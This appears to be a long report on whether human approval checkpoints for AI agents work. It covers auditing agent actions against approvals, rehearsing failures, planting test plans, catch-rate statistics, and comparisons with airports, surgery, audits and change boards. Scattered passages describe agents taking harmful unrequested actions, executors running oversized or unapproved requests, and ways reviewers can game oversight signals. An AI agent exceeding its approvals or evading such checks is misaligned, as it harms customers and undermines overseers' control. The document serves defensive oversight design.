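Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that human oversight rules protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded from the evidence that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He argues that this makes the policies worse than useless, because an agency can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and the agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

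The example company could easily make this mistake. Its managers might allow agents to change live customer data because "a person approves every plan". If that person catches 14% of the harmful plans, between eight and nine of the ten each month still go ahead with her approval on record. Without the checkpoint, the managers might have kept the agents away from live data, so an ineffective checkpoint could leave customers worse off than having no checkpoint.

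Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case and approve or reject it before the agency adopts the algorithm.

Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and agree that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Unlike Green, they conclude that people still have to supervise agents while they run, because agents can act in more ways than developers can test beforehand and some of their mistakes are irreversible. They argue that developers and employers should therefore create the conditions in which people can supervise well. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that reviewers cannot succeed, but it depends on measures that are still largely unproven for agents, and it does not stop a company from using a poor checkpoint as an excuse in the meantime.

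Agudo and colleagues suggest swapping the roles, so that a person decides and the AI gives a second opinion to catch human mistakes. That could suit a court or a welfare office, where an official can consider each case, but hardly a company whose staff use agents because they don't have time to write 500 plans a month.

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that Article 14 is only one of its safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, test for accuracy and keep logs, so the law doesn't allow a human reviewer to make up for a system that fails those requirements. This answers part of Green's objection, since many of the policies he criticised had far fewer other safeguards. But Article 14 doesn't require providers to show what share of errors the overseers catch.

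Green's demand for evidence is the part of his argument that a company can act on without a change in the law. Before giving its agents access to live data, the company can write down the lowest catch rate it would accept and what it will do if reviewers fall short, such as withdrawing the agents' permission to delete tables. A manager who isn't responsible for the agent project should make that decision, because the people who run the project have the most to lose from a bad result.

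## Testing whether a checkpoint works

A company needs separate tests for skipped checkpoints and unexamined approvals. It finds skipped checkpoints by comparing what its AI agents did with what people approved, and unexamined approvals by giving reviewers some requests whose correct answer it already knows.

### Matching actions with approvals

An auditor has to start the comparison from the actions and look for the approval behind each one, because starting from the approvals would miss any deletion that had none. As with the count of exceptions, the list of actions should come from the database's own log. Zhu and Cai similarly call an agent's compliance verifiable only if people can check it against evidence outside the model's own account.

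For every action that needed approval, the auditor looks for an approval of the same request that an authorised person gave beforehand and that was still valid and unused. One week at the example company might look like this:

| Database log | Approval record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:10: executor adds 2,790 rows | Approved Tuesday 11:30, at most 3,000 rows | Match |
| Wednesday 22:40: maintenance script deletes a table | None | Skipped |
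| Thursday 10:00: executor switches the billing program | Approved Thursday 10:20 | Skipped: approval came too late |
| Friday 15:00: executor adds 4,100 rows | Approved Friday 13:00, at most 3,000 rows | Skipped: not the approved request |

A simple count would have shown an approval for both the billing switch and the oversized copy. The executor should have refused both, which suggests it has a defect.

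Plans that ran under an exception need the same check. If 75 plans in a month ran under the exception for postcodes, but five of them changed more than the permitted 50 rows, those five skipped the checkpoint.

A clean result is weak evidence if the log misses some routes to the data. An engineer can test the log by making a harmless change through every known route, such as renaming an empty table with the maintenance script, and checking whether each change appears. Once the log is complete, software can run the comparison every day.

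### Rehearsing the failures

The comparison covers only situations that have already occurred. If reviewers always answer in time, a program that treats silence as approval could run for months before anyone notices the defect. The company should therefore create the awkward situations itself, using a table that holds only invented data:

| Rehearsal | What the company does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
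| Timeout | Leaves a request unanswered past its deadline | The service refuses it |
| Changed request | Raises the limit from 3,000 rows to 30,000 after approval | The executor refuses it |
| Absent reviewer | Sends a request while the administrator and her deputy are away | The request waits, then expires |
| Repeated request | Submits a completed request again | Nothing changes a second time |
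| Lost connection | Disconnects the approval service | The executor does nothing |

The company should judge each rehearsal by the database log, not by the agent's report that the request failed. It should also rehearse on the live system, since a test copy may have different settings, and repeat the rehearsals after every change to the software or to anyone's permissions. The rehearsal with absent reviewers also measures how long work stops. If it stops for two days, staff will probably look for a way around the checkpoint.

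### Why approval rates mislead

Two reviewers with the same approval rate can stop very different amounts of harm. Suppose one administrator refuses all ten harmful plans in a month and 1% of the 490 acceptable ones, while another refuses 3% of the same 500 plans at random. Both approve about 97% of the plans, but the second stops, on average, fewer than one of the ten harmful ones.

| Monthly average | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
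|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans refused | 10 | 0.3 |
| Acceptable plans refused | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful plans that run | 0 | 9.7 |

The approval rate can also change even if the reviewer's standards stay the same. If the agents get worse and write 20 harmful plans a month, the careful reviewer's rate falls to 95%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that she has become stricter.

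An expert who rechecked the refusals would soon identify the random reviewer, because almost none of that reviewer's refusals would be justified. But rechecking only refusals wouldn't reveal the harmful plans a reviewer approved. If a reviewer refused three of the ten harmful plans and nothing else, the expert would find every refusal justified and miss the other seven.

Waiting for damage is also a poor test. With the random reviewer, nearly ten harmful plans run each month, so somebody would probably notice before long, although a billing failure can take a month to appear. But most differences between reviewers are smaller. A reviewer with an 80% catch rate misses an average of two of the ten harmful plans a month, and one with a 60% catch rate misses four. Even if every miss were discovered, the better reviewer would, by chance, miss at least as many as the worse one in more than a fifth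 of months.

### What airports learned from false threat images

Airports have the same difficulty measuring how well their screeners work, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener reports the item. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback it also gives when a screener detects a projected image, misses one, or raises an alarm when nothing was projected.

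The scores appear to measure a real ability. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who detected more of these images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An earlier study by another group found a modest link in one set of data and none in another.

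The scores are less reliable as a measure of how many real threats screeners would catch. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They considered 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% when the software had projected the item onto loose belongings in a tray, but 8% when it had used a bag. Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so the airport's average detection rate of 88% likely overstates how well screeners would detect real ones.

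Planting threats may itself improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In some blocks of trials, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials that contained a target, usually followed by feedback. Detection in the ordinary trials improved in all four experiments. In the last one, it rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in most of the planted trials. The gain for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted.

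Becker and colleagues recommend feedback, but their evidence for it is weaker. People who received feedback detected more targets overall, yet planting did not help them significantly more than it helped people without feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

False alarms did not measurably increase in these experiments, but they were so rare, in most cases below 2%, that a small increase would have been hard to detect. There is reason to expect an increase in harder tasks. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, which lowers both detections and false alarms. Planting more targets could therefore raise both. Screening bags is much harder than finding a letter, and reviewing a plan differs from both, so a company should measure its own false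 rejections.

American airports had trouble running such tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Transportation Security Administration tested its screeners. It found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no results from projected images in 2013. One reason was that incompatible software had left the projection switched off on some new machines. GAO has since marked its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented.

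TSA also hired a contractor to repeat the covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. TSA officials said screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. Local staff had struggled to keep their tests secret, partly because screeners might recognise the people carrying the prohibited items. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed after TSA discussed them with the airports. A company whose reviewers suddenly do very well should consider whether someone warned them about the tests.

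### Planting tests among database plans

The example company's security team could plant 20 tests a month among the 500 real plans, or about 4% of the total. One test might propose deleting a decoy table of invented rows that looks like an old customer list. A small program reads the table once a month. A reviewer who searches the log will find that program, just as she could have found the billing program in the first address plan.

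A test request must cause no harm if the reviewer approves it. The approval service keeps the test requests' numbers in a list that neither reviewers nor agents can read, and the executor discards any approved test. If this safeguard fails, the requested deletion destroys only a decoy.

Before using a test, the team should have two experts independently confirm that a careful reviewer would refuse the plan. Otherwise, a "miss" may only be a difference of opinion. A colleague should also try to tell the tests from real plans in a mixed set. If he can, for example because every decoy table is a week old, reviewers will learn to look for new tables instead of faults.

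The tests should cover different faults, such as a missing program, the wrong database, excessive permissions or a backup that does not work. Past incidents are a good source of tests. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice on one kind of fault may not help with others. The proportion of easy and hard tests should stay about the same from month to month, because a harder set would make the reviewer's performance appear to decline. TSA uses screeners' results to review its test images. It may replace an image that nearly everyone detects with a harder one, and it checks whether an image that many people miss is unrealistically difficult. A company that replaces tests this way should allow for the change in difficulty when it compares months.

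Tests should arrive at random times throughout the working day, including when the queue is long. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport study in which detection stayed stable when screeners had few images per minute. When they had many, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. If the company planted all its tests on quiet mornings, it would miss such a decline.

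The reviewer should know that the company plants tests, but not when. After she decides on a test, the software should tell her it was a test and show where she could have seen the fault. If she approved it, she can then look for the same fault in the other plans she approved that day.

The company should also plant some sound plans that look unusual. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects anything strange would score well. For the same reason, some airport systems that show complete stored images of bags can include harmless ones.

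At 15 minutes each, 20 tests take five hours of the administrator's month, and the security team needs time to write them. The tests also affect the catch rate they measure. Adding 20 test plans to the ten real plans that deserve refusal triples the number she sees, which may keep her more alert. If the company stops testing, it should not assume that the last measured catch rate still applies.

### How many tests are enough

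Suppose the administrator refuses 24 of 30 planted tests. Her measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few tests her true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. With *p* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of tests and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

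For 24 of 30, the Wilson interval is (0.864 ± 0.157)/1.128, or 62.7% to 90.5%, so the administrator might miss more than a third of the faults or fewer than a tenth. A simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when the catch rate is near 0% or 100%. If she had caught all 30, it would give a range of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would be 89% to 100%.

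In Anthropic's experiment, 143 of 1,053 testers refused a dangerous command. The confidence interval for the refusal rate is 11.6% to 15.8%, so the low rate is unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval doesn't account for the experiment's other weaknesses.

It takes more tests to show that the catch rate has fallen. If the administrator catches 24 of 30 in spring and 18 of 30 in autumn, her measured rate drops from 80% to 60%, but a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur roughly one time in ten even if her ability had not changed.

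The company needs about 82 tests in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 80% to 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 20 tests a month, this takes about four months before the suspected change and another four after it. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 294 tests per period, or nearly 15 months before the change and 15 after it.

If the company sets a fixed standard of 80% instead of measuring an earlier period, about 40 tests are enough. It would investigate if the administrator caught 26 or fewer. This rule has a 79% chance of flagging an administrator whose true catch rate is 60%, and about a 2% chance of wrongly flagging one whose true rate is 80%.

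Comparing individual reviewers also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener produced a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them on average. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone's job. By their formula relating reliability to the number of images, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 about 390.

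A manager should therefore not discipline someone for missing four of ten tests. Pooling several reviewers' results gives an answer sooner, but only about the group, and a good average can make one careless person hard to see.

### Other signs and how people can game them

Planted tests accumulate slowly, so a company will want other signs that something may be wrong in the meantime.

| Sign | What it may indicate | How it can mislead | How people can game it |
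|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Very short times suggest that nobody read the request | An expert may recognise a safe plan quickly | Open the request and do something else |
| Refusals with reasons | The reviewer is finding faults | Fewer refusals may mean that the agents have improved | Refuse over trifles or paste in a standard reason |
| Changes to plans | The reviewer is considering the content | A change may be cosmetic, or may remove a necessary step | Make small edits to every plan |
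| Exceptions used | The checkpoint is too slow or too broad | A drop may mean that staff have found a route outside the log | Split a large change to fit an existing exception |

Decision time can sometimes prove that nobody reviewed a request, as with the 1.2 seconds that doctors at Cigna spent on each claim, but it cannot prove that somebody did. In a 2023 study by Buser and colleagues, 22 airport screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. The longer they worked, the faster they decided and the fewer bags they sent for a manual search, but their detection of projected threats declined only when the workload was high. Faster decisions and fewer refusals therefore did not reliably indicate worse detection.

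The airport also did not record whether the bags screeners sent for a search contained anything prohibited, so the share of bags sent was not a false alarm rate. A company makes the same mistake if it counts all refusals as false rejections or all of them as caught errors. A second person has to recheck a sample of the refusals to estimate how many were correct.

Activity is just as ambiguous. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some described long exchanges in which they kept approving actions and asking for repairs but cared only whether the final result worked. A short instruction could come from someone who was not thinking or from someone who knew exactly what to ask for.

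The signs are most useful for deciding which approvals to recheck. If decision times halve in one week, the company can recheck 20 of that week's approvals. A minimum decision time is a poor target because people can meet it by leaving the window open without examining the plan.

### Repairing, moving or removing a checkpoint

In his letter to The Business Times, Pan asks for evidence of where human intervention catches material problems, changes the proposed action, or adds delay without reducing risk. The tests provide much of this evidence and lead to different decisions:

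| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| An action ran without a valid approval, or a rehearsal failed | Close that route at once and repair the enforcement |
| Reviewers miss faults that they could have found from the request and the logs | Repair the review, then test again |
| The necessary fact does not exist yet, or someone else knows it | Move the checkpoint to a later step or another reviewer |
| Review still costs more than it saves, and monitoring can repair the damage | Remove the checkpoint and keep the monitoring |
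| The catch rate is still too low, and the damage is permanent | Take the permission away from the agents |

Suppose the company requires a catch rate of at least 60%. If the administrator catches 24 of 30, the lower end of the interval is 62.7%, so she just passes. If she catches 21 of 30, the interval is about 52% to 83%, and the company can't yet tell whether she meets the minimum. It could keep testing her while she reviews recoverable plans, but for permanent deletions it should treat this result as a failure until more tests settle it.

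The right repair depends on why the checkpoint failed. If the administrator misses the program that reads the decoy table only on busy days, she needs fewer plans to review. If she misses it on quiet days too, the request may have to show recent use of the table more clearly. If nobody can detect a fault until the agent has copied the data, the checkpoint belongs after the copy, because a better screen will not help.

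By the earlier cost formula, reviewing the company's recoverable plans breaks even at a catch rate of about 14%. The interval for Anthropic's testers includes that figure, so even 1,053 results would not be enough to tell whether such reviewers were worth their cost. A reviewer whose interval is entirely below 14% after repairs costs more than she saves on these plans. A low number of refusals is not by itself a reason to remove a checkpoint, because harmful plans may be rare.

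Somebody also has to act on the results. Defense Daily, citing GAO, reports that between 2015 and September 2018 TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a new process for fixing them, which formally resolved none. Each failed test at the company should have a named owner and a repair deadline, and the agents should lose the permission concerned if the deadline passes without a repair.

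The company should repeat the assessment when agents take on new tasks, since the old tests may no longer resemble the plans reviewers see. If reviewers do badly at a legally required checkpoint, the company should set the agents' permissions as though nobody were reviewing the plans.

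## Whether prior approval improves outcomes

A reviewer who rejects most plans with planted faults can evidently judge plans, but her employer may be no better off for requiring her approval. Monitoring might have repaired the same damage for less money, or machine review might have stopped the same plans within seconds. Measuring the benefit requires comparing outcomes with and without human approval. Very few such comparisons exist for AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from public spending, hospitals and software teams.

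### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires approved and unapproved work to be similar. Companies usually require approval for their riskiest work, which makes approval look less effective than it is. Suppose the example company makes 500 plans a month. Of the 100 that include a permanent deletion, 6% are harmful, compared with 1% of the other 400. If the administrator reviews only the plans with deletions and catches 60% of the harmful ones, 2.4% of the reviewed plans still do damage, compared with 1% of the unreviewed ones. Someone who saw only these last two figures would conclude that review more than doubles the rate of harm, when it cut the rate among reviewed plans from 6% to 2.4%. Randomly assigning similar plans to be reviewed or not avoids this mistake.

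The company also needs to count the same harms in both groups, including harm caused by waiting, such as wrong addresses that stay in the ordering program until somebody approves the correction. It should follow each plan until after the next monthly billing run. Whoever assesses the harm should not know which plans a person approved.

Whether prior approval improves outcomes also depends on what it is compared with. In the earlier cost figures, review prevents much less loss where monitoring already repairs most of the damage. A company that drops human approval will seldom leave its agents unchecked, so the fair comparison is with later monitoring or machine review.

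### Experiments with AI agents

No experiment appears to have compared the damage from the same agent work under prior human approval and under later monitoring. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they engaged the person, so the study does not isolate the effect of deciding before an action instead of after it.

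The experiments described earlier don't fill the gap, because nobody repaired mistakes afterwards in the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues. In Yan's experiment, even in the group with machine review, a person decided every case of overreach.

Two tests compare reviewing actions before and after they take effect, but with AI models in place of people. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.7% of 682 coding tasks ended in harm when a model judged each command's effects before they became final, compared with 21.2% when the agent saw the effects afterwards and could undo them, and 19.7% with no approval. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Undoing a command could not help once a password had left the system. The agent also had to decide for itself what to undo, so the result is little evidence about review by someone else,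 such as a colleague who checks the database the next morning.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether models could correct the same failures both after a run and during it. An agent issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock figures in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one test, a model saw the whole record of a run, was told it had failed, and chose one action to replace. The software then restored the state before that action and let the agent continue. In the other test, the model watched the run and saw each irreversible action before it happened. It could replace one of them, but it wasn't told whether the run would fail, and it had to make an average of 17 decisions per run.

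Canale and Soulis measured how much more often the agent succeeded after the replacement action than when the software replayed the original one. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five that supervised live. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than afterwards. Skill at explaining a failure may therefore be a poor guide to skill at preventing one. If the same is true of people, the person who investigates a company's incidents best may not be its best approver.

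However, the gap between the two scores doesn't show that later monitoring is better, because the model that worked afterwards already knew that something had gone wrong. The software could also take back refunds and emails after they were sent, which no real company can do.

People who check work afterwards miss many mistakes too. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants repaired only 39% of the silent defects in finished work. Many teams also lack proper monitoring after the work is done. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, found that only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions. If a team without logs or audits dropped approval, it would often learn of a mistake only when something broke.

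The same study found that developers who watch their agents, interrupting when needed, read approval requests less closely. This is a correlation, and developers who read requests carelessly may prefer to watch. But if watching makes developers less careful at the checkpoint, combining it with prior approval gives less protection than the cost formula assumes.

### Manual approval and machine review in real use

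Anthropic has compared human approval with machine review among people working on their own projects, which the experiment with 1,053 testers could not do. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 corresponded to deleting rows from a live database.

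At that level or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under machine review. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind its system flagged. Suppose the system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 sessions under manual approval and 3,000 of 100,000 under machine review. Then 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the machine-reviewed sessions would have contained serious unrequested harm, so manual approval would have the better record. If the system instead flagged fewer sessions under machine review, machine review's real advantage would be larger than the published one. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the owners of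 those accounts may work differently from other users.

Users also chose between manual approval and machine review. Someone might keep manual approval on when changing a live database, because the work is dangerous, and use machine review for a hobby project. Serious harm would then be more common under manual approval even if both methods were equally good at preventing it.

A person did not necessarily approve each harmful action under "manual approval", because the broad standing rules described earlier apply in that mode. They do not apply under machine review, so part of the 6.3% may reflect skipped approvals, which a company could prevent without replacing its reviewers.

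The grading adds further doubt because a model graded how harmful an action was and whether the user had asked for it, and Anthropic reports no check of these grades against human judgement. If the grader and the machine review make the same mistakes about what users wanted, the grades would undercount the unrequested harm that machine review let through. Anthropic also has the same commercial interest in these figures as in its experiment with testers. An outside group with access to all sessions could settle most of these doubts.

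In an earlier test by Anthropic, machine review missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with the same product and 19.7% without approval, but they ran the product with another company's model. Neither test included human reviewers.

These results make it plausible that machine review stops more harm than users who click through requests in the middle of their work, but they don't show that it stops more than a database administrator who has 15 minutes to review each plan.

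### People supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether human supervision of an AI agent protects people from websites designed to mislead them. Such a site might pre-tick a box that shares the user's personal data, or hide an extra charge. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulation. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on the other eight.

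Participants watched recordings of the agent. They could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. On average over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. Tang and colleagues' table shows better results with supervision in ten tasks, equal results in four and worse results in two, although they write that supervision helped in 14. With about 11 people per task in each condition, the differences on individual tasks are unreliable.

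The agent may account for more of the improvement than its supervisors do. When Operator ran without supervision in the first part of the study, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five most resemble a checkpoint because the person had to decide. Supervisors avoided them 54% of the time on average, with results ranging from 25% to 82%, while people working alone avoided them 33% of the time.

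Participants often protected themselves by stopping when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Every website contained a manipulation, so the study could not measure false rejections, and a supervisor who stopped nearly everything would have done well. Supervisors reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations than people working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said they had not seen the others.

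The study compared supervising an agent with doing the task oneself. It had no group that let the agent finish and then cancelled unwanted orders or subscriptions. Users of a shopping site could often do this, but they could not take back personal data that the site had already passed on.

### Approval and audits in public spending

Governments have long required officials to get approval before spending money. The economists Bandiera, Best and colleagues tested the effect in a large experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 officials who buy everyday supplies for public offices (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, 2021). An accounting office has to approve the payments for these purchases.

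The researchers randomly gave some officials more authority. These officials received cash they could spend without asking first, and the accounting office could ask them only for the documents on a fixed list. A second group could earn bonuses for getting good value, a third had both changes, and a fourth had neither.

Officials with more authority paid about 9% less for comparable goods, with no loss of quality. The saving was larger where the accounting office tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Suppliers who expect to wait months for their money have a reason to charge more. Bonuses alone had little effect, except where approvals came promptly.

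The 9% already accounts for some of the harm that approval is supposed to prevent, because any official who used the new freedom to overpay a friend would have raised the average price. So on these purchases, the approvers' delays and demands cost more than their checks saved. The experiment limited the approvers' power but did not remove it, so it does not show what would happen without any approval.

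The result probably applies to routine agent work where each mistake is small, such as ordering stationery or correcting postcodes, but less well to permanent deletions, where a single mistake can do more harm than years of delay. The Punjab officials also knew their suppliers and were accountable for what they bought, whereas an agent may know neither the supplier nor the office that needs the goods.

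Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested later checks in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Before construction began, some villages were told that government auditors would certainly examine the project (the usual chance was about 4%). Engineers later sampled the finished roads to estimate their true cost and compared it with the accounts. The share of spending that nobody could account for was 19.2% in the villages told to expect an audit and 27.7% in the others.

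Villages in the audit group lost less money, although nobody approved their purchases in advance. Most of the reduction in losses came from the threat of an audit, since the auditors could not fix a road already built with too little gravel. Some officials adapted by hiring more of their relatives, which the auditors were less likely to punish.

A warning about future audits gives an AI agent no comparable reason to be careful, because it has no job or reputation to lose. The warning may influence the staff who give the agent its tasks and permissions. Otherwise, monitoring agents is useful only if it leads to repairs, so its value depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. Olken's experiment also had no group with stricter prior approval, so it supports audits but doesn't show whether they work better than prior approval.

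### Checklists before surgery

A surgical checklist resembles a checkpoint before an irreversible step. The team pauses to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. The study compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

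Ontario later had its hospitals adopt checklists, and the effect was much smaller. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted its checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

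Both studies compared hospitals with themselves at an earlier time, so other changes during those months could have affected the results. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part, and their staff knew researchers were collecting data. Some of these hospitals also had more room to improve than Ontario's, where deaths were already rare.

Differences in how staff used the checklist may explain part of the gap. In the eight hospitals, observers recorded six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a completed form does not show that the team stopped and checked. Similarly, a company's count of approvals does not show that reviewers examined the plans they approved.

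Checklists also have advantages that most agent checkpoints lack. The people who answer the questions are in the room with the patient, they can look up what they don't know, and the pause takes a few minutes. Each question, such as whether the patient has received antibiotics, has a definite answer. The database administrator could use a similar list for deletions, but it would cover only the faults that somebody had thought of in advance.

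### A stop on a drug order

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of a computer system that blocked almost all orders for warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotics can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either the system or standard practice.

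The stop changed what clinicians prescribed. They did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert after 57% of the 194 alerts in the group with the stop, compared with 14% of 148 in the comparison group. But four patients had their treatment delayed, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin, and the ethics board ended the trial early.

If clinicians with the stop had behaved like the others, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The stop therefore led them to drop about 85 more orders, or 21 for each known delay. The trial measured prescriptions but not bleeds, so it doesn't establish whether the stop prevented enough harm to justify the delays. If one in 100 of these combinations led to a serious bleed, the stop would have prevented about one, while causing four delays that could themselves have been dangerous.

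The stop applied a fixed rule, so the trial tested enforcement more than human review. It shows that software can change the decisions of trained people who would otherwise go ahead, and that enforcing a rule so strictly does harm in cases it wasn't designed for. A reviewer who knew the patients might have approved those four orders immediately. The example company's emergency override is meant for such cases.

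### Outside approval of software changes

Software teams' work most closely matches that of agents, but the evidence is weaker. DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google Cloud, surveys people in the industry about how their organisations release changes. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), by Forsgren, Smith and colleagues, reported that organisations requiring approval from an outside body, such as a change board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. The survey found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

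The first finding follows partly from how DORA defines performance, which includes how quickly and how often a team releases software. Any approval that takes time will therefore lower a team's rating. The finding on failed changes is more informative, because approval is meant to prevent failures.

This finding is a correlation from a survey taken at one time, so it cannot show whether change boards raise failure rates. A company with fragile systems or a history of failures has more reason to set up a board, and its failure rate might be worse without one. The answers are also respondents' own estimates, and developers who dislike the board may judge it harshly.

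DORA suggests that slow approval leads teams to combine many changes into one large release, which is harder to check and repair. This could happen with agents too. If each plan waits two days for approval, staff will ask for bigger plans, and the administrator will find it harder to see which step might break the billing program.

DORA recommends that teammates review each other's changes during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. A teammate can usually read the change itself, while a board that meets once a week sees a summary. The survey therefore gives little reason to abandon review by the database administrator, who can search the logs, and more reason not to send the same plan on to a committee that can't search them.

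### Why the results differ

The cases vary in more than one way at once:

| Case | Evidence | Can anyone undo the harm? | What the approver can see | Delay | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in Punjab | Randomised | Partly | Documents about the purchase | Up to the end of the year | Payment required approval |
| Roads in Indonesia | Randomised, later audits only | Hardly | The finished road and its accounts | None before building | Audits were certain |
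| Surgical checklists | Before and after | Often not | The patient and the records | Minutes | Partial where observed, near-complete where self-reported |
| Drug orders | Randomised, fixed rule | Often not | The two drugs | Harmful for four patients | Enforced by software |
| Software changes | Survey | Often | Usually a summary | Days or longer in many firms | Self-reported |
| Flagged agent sessions | Comparison of users' own choices | Varies | One command | Until the user answers | Users could waive requests |

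The three randomised experiments are the most reliable, and none shows that prior human approval reduces damage. In Punjab, less approval led to lower prices. In Indonesia, later audits reduced losses on their own. In Philadelphia, an enforced rule changed decisions but delayed treatment. The most favourable result for prior checks comes from the study of eight hospitals, which had no concurrent comparison group, and the larger study in Ontario did not reproduce it.

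This is weaker evidence against approval than it may seem, because no experiment tested approval where it should help most. In Punjab, an unnecessary purchase wasted only a little money. Nobody has randomly removed approval from permanent deletions or large payments, and few organisations would agree to such an experiment, so the case for approving these steps rests on the reasoning behind the cost formula.

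Prior approval seems to work better when the approver can see more of what is being approved. A surgical team can look at the patient, while a change board or an accounting office mostly sees paperwork. Results were better for surgical teams, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish that visibility was the reason. The pattern is consistent with tests on agents, where users who see one command at a time catch little.

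Delay is the best-documented drawback of prior approval. It appears in two of the randomised experiments, on purchases and on drugs, and in the software surveys. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted machine review completed about 25% more code changes, but this may be because keen users both adopt new features early and produce more. A company that measures only the harm its reviewers prevent, and not the delay they cause, will overrate its checkpoint.

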